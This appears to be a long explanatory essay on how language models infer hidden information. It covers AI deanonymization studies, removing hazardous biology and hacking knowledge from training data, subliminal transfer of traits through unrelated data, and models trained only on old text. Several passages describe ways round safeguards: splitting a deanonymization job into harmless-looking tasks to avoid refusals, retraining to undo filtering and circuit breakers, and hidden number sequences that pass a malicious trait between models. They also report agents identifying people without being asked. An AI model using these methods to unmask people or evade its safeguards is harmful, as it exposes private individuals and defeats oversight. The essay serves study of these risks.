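Eight billion is about 2^33, so 33 bits of information are enough to single out any living person, and a few ordinary facts supply most of those bits.

| Fact | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular town of 100,000 people | 16.3 | 100,000 |
| Has a job that one person in 500 has | 9.0 | 200 |
| Was born in a particular year (one of about 45 for working people) | 5.5 | 4 |
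| Is a woman | 1.0 | 2 |

One more fact, such as whether she has children, might be enough to identify her. The town supplies about half the bits, while a city of ten million would supply only 9.6. Facts that tend to go together supply fewer bits than the table suggests. For example, learning that somebody is a miner narrows the possibilities much less if you already know they live in a mining town.

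The calculation also assumes that every fact is right. GPT-4 was correct about location 86% of the time, occupation 72% and age 78%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right for only about 48% of people. Many users also reveal too little. Staab and colleagues found an average of 2.3 attributes per user and could tell the occupations of only 79 of the 520 users.

Even when a description fits only one person, finding that person's name requires an anchor, such as a staff page that lists the same facts next to the name. Cretan place names were the anchor for Ventris.

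### Matching accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find such anchors by themselves. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

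A second experiment measured the effect of the number of candidates. The researchers had a program search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. The program used language models to summarise the accounts, draw up a shortlist and compare the most likely matches. It could decline to answer, and the researchers set its threshold for answering so that 90% of its answers were right. An older statistical method matched only 0.1% of people at that precision.

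| Candidate accounts | Bits needed to pick one | People correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 16.4 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 19.9 | 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 26.6 | 27% |

Each tenfold increase in candidates means the program needs 3.3 more bits of information to identify someone, but the share of people it matches falls by only about nine percentage points. This suggests that people differ widely in how much they reveal. Adding candidates hides people who revealed barely enough to be identified, but others revealed far more than that. The results are less stable at 99% precision, where the program matched 45% of people in the main experiment but 33% in the one that varied the number of candidates.

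The amount of text matters more. Lermen and colleagues also took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several forums and split each user's film opinions into two profiles. At 90% precision, the program correctly matched 3% of the pairs with one film in common, 23% of those with five to nine and 48% of those with ten or more.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a well-known case, the film ratings that Netflix once published without names. In the version of the task with the least data, the agents recovered 79% of identities, compared with 56% for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked to.

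### Naming the author of a single text

The newest models can often identify an author without a search. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, and Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

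A single review can't contain 33 bits about its author for a reader who has never heard of that author. Fable 5.2 makes up the difference with what it learned about people in training. The researchers had it rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. (An AI system might likewise recognise the people who run it, if they have published enough.)

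Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though there were only about 30 stories in each group. Models can also infer a lot from subject matter. In a test on 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 could name at least one author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords about the topic, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

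A list of candidates also helps. The conference had published the names of 3,672 reviewers, which cuts the information needed to identify a reviewer from 33 bits to about 12. With this list, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of 2,000 sampled reviews, up from 55% without it. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

More computation can partly make up for a weak prior. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts about which it had little prior information, but only from 0% to 8% on accounts about which it had none.

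### Easy targets and false matches

Most of the people in these tests were easier to find than someone trying to hide. The Hacker News users had published their own names, and conference reviewers tend to have published papers. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 fictional interviews using facts from the web pages of real people, who had all introduced themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The best AI agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. But when Wen and Li tried to identify participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a weaker model for the real interviews, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the right answers, so the true risk could be higher. Still, many real people have no matching web page, while every fictional interview was designed to have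 one.

The models' training data may also have included the right answers. For example, it might have contained a Hacker News profile with the LinkedIn link that the researchers later removed. Lermen and colleagues replied that models did better when they reasoned for longer, so memory could not explain everything. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models recall people they have little information about, which weakens that reply. The conference reviews are better evidence, because nobody had published them or revealed who wrote them.

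Precision also depends on how many people have a match at all. In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, everyone had one. Let π be the share of people who do. The program matches a share t of them correctly and a share w wrongly, and it names somebody for a share f of the people who have no match. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a program names the correct match for 50% of the people who have one, names a wrong match for another 5% of them, and names a match for 1% of the people who have none. If everyone has a match, 91% of the program's answers are right, but if only one person in a hundred has one, that falls to 32%.

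A program can compensate by answering only when its confidence is very high. Lermen and colleagues calculated that a version of theirs would still identify about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That would require the program to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million users without a match. They tested 5,000 such users, far too few to establish so low a rate.

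Some models' confidence is more reliable than others'. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, such confident wrong names made up 5.1% of answers. These mistakes can harm people who had nothing to do with the text. In Wen and Li's tests, agents sometimes missed the right person even though the name had appeared in their search results, and in 82% of those cases they named someone else.

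### What defenders have tried

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their interviews, using 12 versions of the attack. They chose interviews that at least one version had already solved, so the success rate without any defence is high.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Deleting passages flagged by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35% |
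| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

Masking, the standard anonymization method, protected people the least. The best attacker still identified 85% of them after masking, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. Adding false details protected people much better, but it makes the interview less useful to honest readers. Some models also detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

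The privacy instruction has the lowest figure but is the weakest protection against a determined attacker, who can leave it out. Its effect also varied widely by model, with success rates from 0% to 58%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but so far models rarely refuse them. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 refused fewer than 2% of requests sent through Anthropic's API. When the researchers used Claude Code instead, it gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments, so a higher refusal rate is possible. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop a careful attacker, who can split the job into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising and ranking profiles.

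Authors can also have an AI model rewrite their text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that AI polishing reduces variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%, which should leave fewer clues in the style. When Desai and colleagues asked a model to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on unpublished reviews. However, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that rewriting people's requests to chatbots made almost no difference. Such requests often describe the user's own work and problems, and a faithful rewrite has to keep those details.

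Deleting old posts keeps them out of future searches and perhaps out of future training data, but it has no effect on models that have already learned from them.

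## Removing facts from an AI model's training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing all text on it from the training data. Developers do this mainly with material that might help somebody build a weapon or break into computers. Removal can fail because filtering misses some documents, or because the model can infer the removed information from the documents that remain.

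### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can rebuild a fact from such implications. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a specialised set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a hidden one with a meaningless name. One example gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact.

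After training, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it the distances again. Across five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also say which country a city was in, and it did fairly well at telling the local food from that of neighbouring countries. This is *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses conclusions that it drew from its training data but that appear neither in its prompt nor in any single training document.

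The distances contain far more information than is needed to identify the city. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts the city on a large circle that passes close to Paris and London. The distance from a second known city gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third distance normally shows which point is correct. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. Surprisingly, it combined them even though its training on them involved only predicting distances and directions.

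The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not guess the answer from a nearby city. They also added small random errors to the distances, so it could not match them exactly with figures it had memorised. They then tried four other tasks.

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
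| Locations | The distance or direction from a hidden city to a known one | Which city it was | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How often the coin landed heads | Inaccurate, but its answers leaned the right way |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote a correct definition for most of the simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
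| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values was odd or even | Whether each value was 0 or 1 | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% |

The parity task resembles Shannon's smallest cipher, in which neither the key nor the coded digit alone reveals the message. Suppose that X1, X2 and X3 are each 0 or 1, and that there are three clues: X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even, and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Each clue alone leaves every variable equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a censor who checked the clues one at a time would find nothing to remove. But the first and third clues together show that X3 is 0, and the second then shows that X2 is 0, so X1 must be 1.

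With the coins, the model had to combine many pieces of very weak evidence. One flip gives about 0.01 bits of information about whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. The fine-tuned models were not very accurate when asked for the coin's probability of heads. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on.

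A model might also get some answers right by giving the same reply, such as "x + 14", whichever function you ask about. The researchers therefore compared how often it gave the right definition for a function with how often it gave that same definition when asked about the others. The second rate was the baseline, and GPT-3.5 beat it even for rules it was unlikely to have seen often before, such as x + 883. It had more trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

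Putting the examples in the prompt instead of the training data worked worse. Given up to 200 examples and no chance to reason in writing, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the locations, coins and parity tasks. This suggests that the model trained on the examples had inferred the hidden facts during training rather than while answering.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4, a more capable model than GPT-3.5, on the four tasks other than functions, and it did better on all four. Its distance predictions were off by about 180 km on average, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, it was no better at predicting the training examples but was better at answering questions about the facts underlying them. This suggests that more capable models are better at this kind of inference, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

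### From a hidden name to a missing fact

The experiment differs from real censorship because GPT-3.5's training data still included facts about Paris. The model already knew where Paris was and what people ate there, and it could use the known cities as reference points. It only had to learn that a new label referred to Paris, which took about 13 bits of information if it considered 10,000 cities equally likely. A model that has never read about a hazardous technique would have to work out the technique itself, which might take thousands of bits.

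The training data were also unusually helpful, since every example related to one of the hidden facts. Ordinary training text contains a few relevant hints among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety.

In another respect, the experiment understates what a current system could do, because the models had to answer without reasoning in writing. A system that can reason at length could recall relevant facts one by one and combine them. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised more authors when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning may also help a system rebuild a missing fact.

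In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on a different inference. (Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most plausible explanation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn.) They fine-tuned the model on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their answers. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross answered only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The researchers then put sample answers in the model's conversation history, as if it had written them, and asked it what its name was and how it behaved.

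GPT-4o could often identify itself as Pangolin after seeing answers in German, but it struggled with the other two names. It became less likely to say "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's answers. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. It picked up the habit more strongly if it had first been trained on the description of Axolotl. So a description in the training data can change what a model learns from later examples, even if no document connects the two.

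A model can also learn something general from examples that never state it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. On other subjects, the model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. The paper also cites a study in which a model was fine-tuned on insecure programs, with no comment on their quality, and could afterwards describe the code it wrote as insecure. These models had already learned about the 19th century and computer security, just as GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris. None of these experiments shows a model rebuilding a body of knowledge it never had.

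### Filtering out hazardous biology

The most direct test of filtering is to train two models from scratch, one with the unwanted documents and one without. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone cause a disease outbreak. Their models had 6.9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained each model on 550 billion *tokens*, or words and pieces of words.

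Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms on a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which lets through about 92% of documents cheaply.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain hazardous material. The filter removes those above a set threshold.

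The classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The "strong" version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total. The "weak" version used the classifier, but only on about the last tenth of the training data.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46%, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

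A filtered model also has to withstand attempts to restore the removed knowledge. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the file that holds its parameters, can train it further. Earlier safeguards change the model after its main training, and attackers can usually undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models relearned slowly and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards.

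Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. An attacker who can run that much training can probably run several times more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the papers and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to assemble.

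Putting the missing material in the prompt is much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them, as Gemini could with the example sentences in the Kalamang grammar book.

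A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of hazardous text, and it prevented the models from using the abstracts. But retraining a model and then giving it the abstracts defeated every combination of safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use text it is given, because the company could let trusted researchers connect the model to a library that other users cannot reach.

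The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, to see if this worked better than only removing facts. It did not reliably help, and it often raised the models' scores on the tests. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the vocabulary to guess better, since even a false document can show which concepts belong together.

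### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and still misses some hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Short hazardous passages can also appear in documents about something else. In a harmless example of this, developers noticed years ago that GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

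In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier read the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. The most effective version of their method replaced every medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the marker.

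Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted medical text. The largest model with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The largest model with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one of them, when asked about bone cysts, called them a type of bacteria. Filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but did not affect their performance in other subjects.

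Filtering became more effective as the models grew. A larger model should be better at exploiting whatever medical text slips through, and the filtered models did keep improving with size, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. If a developer used a million times as much computation as the largest of these models took, and filtering still slowed learning by a factor of 7,000, the filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 140 times the computation of that largest model. The slowdown would probably be greater at that scale, but filtering would still delay learning rather than prevent it.

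The 7,000-fold slowdown is also less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew with the square of model size, and their largest model used only about 870 times as much computation as their smallest.

When the researchers deliberately reversed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks slightly suspicious, but this also removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter.

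A model can still recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data. The researchers found that their filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's did. They also trained the models to refuse medical questions. The models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model, while the model with document filtering also refused many ordinary requests. A model may therefore be able to detect a gap in its training data, since it can tell the removed subject from others without knowing what the missing text said.

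### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't depend on labelling every document correctly. Labelling billions of documents accurately is expensive, and many ideas have both harmful and useful applications. They also expect mislabelled text to become a bigger problem as models improve, because better models need fewer examples to learn from.

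Their method lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a part that the developer can delete. It reserves a small share of the parameters in every layer for that subject and then treats three groups of text differently:

1. When the model reads text labelled as unwanted, training changes only the reserved parameters.
2. When it reads text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
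3. When it reads text with no clear label, training changes everything as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

An ordinary filter would fail on the third group, because the whole model would learn from any unwanted text in it. With this method, training on the labelled examples has already started to build knowledge of the subject in the reserved part of the model. Unlabelled text on the same subject tends to use that knowledge, so most of what the model learns from it also goes into the reserved part.

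Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have leaked all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

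They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared the new method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It took about 5% to 6% more computation.

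The table shows how much biology text each model had to be retrained on to match a model that had never lost its knowledge of biology. The first row is for a standard method meant to remove knowledge from a model after training.

| Method | Text needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Forgetting after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
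| Removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

The new method resisted retraining about as well as the strict filter and retained more knowledge of subjects close to biology, but its model did slightly worse on general knowledge than either filtered model. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, not what they could do. The researchers expect the method to share the main weakness of filtering, which is that a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt.

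One training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. However, the full model exists until the developer deletes the reserved part, and anyone who stole it before then would get everything. The method also doesn't prevent a model from using the knowledge during training, since the full model has it throughout.

### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has applied filtering to a much larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company planned to let anyone download the weights and did not want to raise the level of freely available hacking ability.

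On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Training had added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of them. But the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another freely available model, which scored 85.7%. The cuts achieved the company's aim, but the released model is still much better at exploiting software flaws than Kimi K3.

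The way Moonshot built the model probably explains much of this. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, so it began with whatever K3 had learned. K3 was already fairly capable. In a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Filtering the later training data could limit what K3.1 Pro learned next, but couldn't remove what it had inherited from K3.

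The additional training also covered hundreds of other kinds of task, including long programming projects. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one coding test, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read code closely, work out what the program does with unexpected input, and keep trying until something works. Programmers use much the same skills to find bugs. Moonshot could remove examples of attacks from the training data, but a model without these skills would be of little use as a programmer.

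### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The results on biology and hacking suggest different conclusions, perhaps partly because of what the developers tried to remove. Suppose a training set contains someone's seven-digit phone number and the statement that 17 × 24 = 408. The phone number takes about 23 bits to specify, and if its digits are random, no other document supplies them. A model therefore can't infer the phone number once every copy is removed, but a model that can multiply can still work out 17 × 24 without having seen the answer.

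Most real knowledge falls between these two. The result of a laboratory measurement is closer to the phone number, because theory may narrow the possible values but often can't determine which is right. A method for finding flaws in software is closer to the multiplication, because it follows from how computers work. A model can also practise finding flaws by attacking a test machine. When an attack works, the model learns something that didn't have to be in its training data, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. A model without a laboratory can't check a guess about biology in this way.

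Facts are also easier to find in the training data than the sources of general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a filter can locate, while general tendencies do not depend on any particular document. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because the models had not learned to recognise what they were supposed to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues think this problem affects tendencies more than knowledge, and the medical models that learned to refuse after token filtering are some evidence for this.

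The evidence for this distinction is still indirect. The biology models were small, and their developers filtered the data from the beginning. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot made its cuts after the model had finished its main training. The biology models were also tested on factual questions, while Kimi was tested on practical tasks. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to filter attacks out of a large model's data from the start and then measure how much hacking it learned from programming alone. They would also need to give a filtered biology model plenty of time to reason out the missing facts, instead of testing only whether it remembered them.

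Rathi and Radford's classifier finds text about a subject, but they note that text about other subjects may also improve the skill a developer wants to remove. A puzzle book, for example, might make a model better at breaking into computers, and a filter that looks for text about hacking would not remove it. In principle, a developer could measure how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted skill and remove whatever contributes most. For a skill as general as finding bugs, this would remove much of the text that makes the model useful.

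### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Training text sometimes has no visible connection to the behaviour it produces in a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

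The researchers got a similar result with a harmful trait. Their teacher was a model that had become generally malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect normally requires the student to start from the same parameters as the teacher, or nearly the same. It mostly disappeared when the researchers paired models from unrelated families. The student also has to train on the numbers, since putting them in its prompt had no such effect.

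A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that both models start with the parameters θ, and that learning to love owls changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output depends on the parameters near θ. The student begins at θ and takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If it minimises the squared difference, that step is

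η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by Δ:

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's output on that input has changed. This holds whether the input is about numbers, weather or anything else. But if the student starts from different parameters, its J is different, and a step that copies the teacher's numbers may not bring it any closer to a preference for owls.

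Only a model that has the same starting point and trains on the numbers can therefore pick up their connection with owls. A person reading the numbers could not find it, and neither could a filter that checks text for meaning, however thorough.

This matters to developers because they often train new models on text written by older ones. If an older model knows a forbidden subject and the new model starts as a copy of its unfiltered ancestor, harmless-looking text might pass on some of that knowledge. So far, experiments with language models have shown this only for preferences and general tendencies, which take few bits to specify. They have not shown that lists of numbers can transmit a technical procedure. But in a separate experiment with small image-recognition networks, a student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits without training on any pictures of digits.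 It had only learned to copy some unrelated outputs that a teacher with the same starting parameters produced from images of random noise.

A developer can largely avoid the problem by training a new model from random weights. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers first made a model suppress a subject, then trained a new model from scratch to imitate it. The new model had about as little knowledge of the subject as one trained only on harmless data.

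## Language models trained only on old text

Some researchers train a model only on text written before a certain date, which withholds far more than a filter that removes one subject, such as hazardous biology. If the model arrives at a discovery made after that date, it must have inferred the discovery from what people already knew, unless the answer reached the model some other way.

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

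A model trained only on text from before general relativity would have many of the clues that Einstein used, including special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces and the shift in Mercury's orbit, which a system that sees only a falling apple would lack. But much of this work was in German, and the best-known models with early cutoffs were trained mainly on English text.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) doubts that a language model could pass this test. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations and therefore had to guess its starting assumptions, a step Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of. Scarce data can still rule out many theories, because the new theory had to agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's theory in ordinary conditions and give the right figure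 for the precession of Mercury's orbit. It is less clear whether a model could find a theory that meets all these conditions.

### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar test with an earlier cutoff. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, and Hla trained it in stages:

1. The model learned to predict about 22 billion tokens of old English text.
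2. It continued with a collection of physics texts.
3. It practised on example conversations, so that it would answer questions.
4. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for its reasoning about experiments that contradict 19th-century physics.

One of these experiments showed the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Light of the wrong colour knocks out no electrons, however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy.

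Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes GPT-1900's results, drawing on science writer Philip Ball's Nature article about the "Einstein test". GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop the thought. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

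A good answer would be stronger evidence if the model had received less help. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a closed elevator, which contains one of the central ideas of general relativity. Einstein needed years to turn that idea into equations, but the model did not have to come up with the idea itself. The choice of experiments is also a hint, because Hla knew which puzzles later overturned physics.

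The rewards could have passed on more information. A reward that only marks an answer as good or bad carries up to one bit. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, that version was trained for 385 steps of reinforcement learning. Even with one graded answer per step, the rewards could carry up to 385 bits, far more than it takes to single out one idea. How much the model learned this way depends on whether the grader rewarded the modern explanation or only clear reasoning about the contradiction.

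The same card lists a physics score of 0.58 for the version but doesn't give the scale. According to the card, the version was saved at the point in training where the score peaked. Scores fluctuate during training, so choosing the highest one tends to overstate how good the model is.

Some of the training text was also too recent. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which Hla published under the name mhla, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The physics reasoning models were built on the model described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which was also trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Those texts could have covered Max Planck's proposal, made in December 1900, that hot objects give off energy in fixed amounts. Hla built a separate series of models using only pre-1900 text. Unless the answer about pulses came from that series,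 it may partly reflect Planck's idea.

### What Talkie-1930 could learn and predict

Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program, although its training text was meant to predate digital computers. They showed it some short Python programs and gave it 100 chances to solve each new problem.

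Talkie solved a few of the programming problems. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text with a Caesar cipher, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that Talkie understands inverse functions. This is weak evidence, because a model that copied the example and changed one symbol at random would also succeed now and then. Scores rose slowly with model size, but models trained on the web did far better.

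The researchers also measured how well Talkie could predict nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. They calculated the surprisal of each description in bits per byte of text, which is lower for events the model can partly predict. Surprisal rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise probably comes from new words and names, which would raise surprisal even if the model could predict the general course of events.

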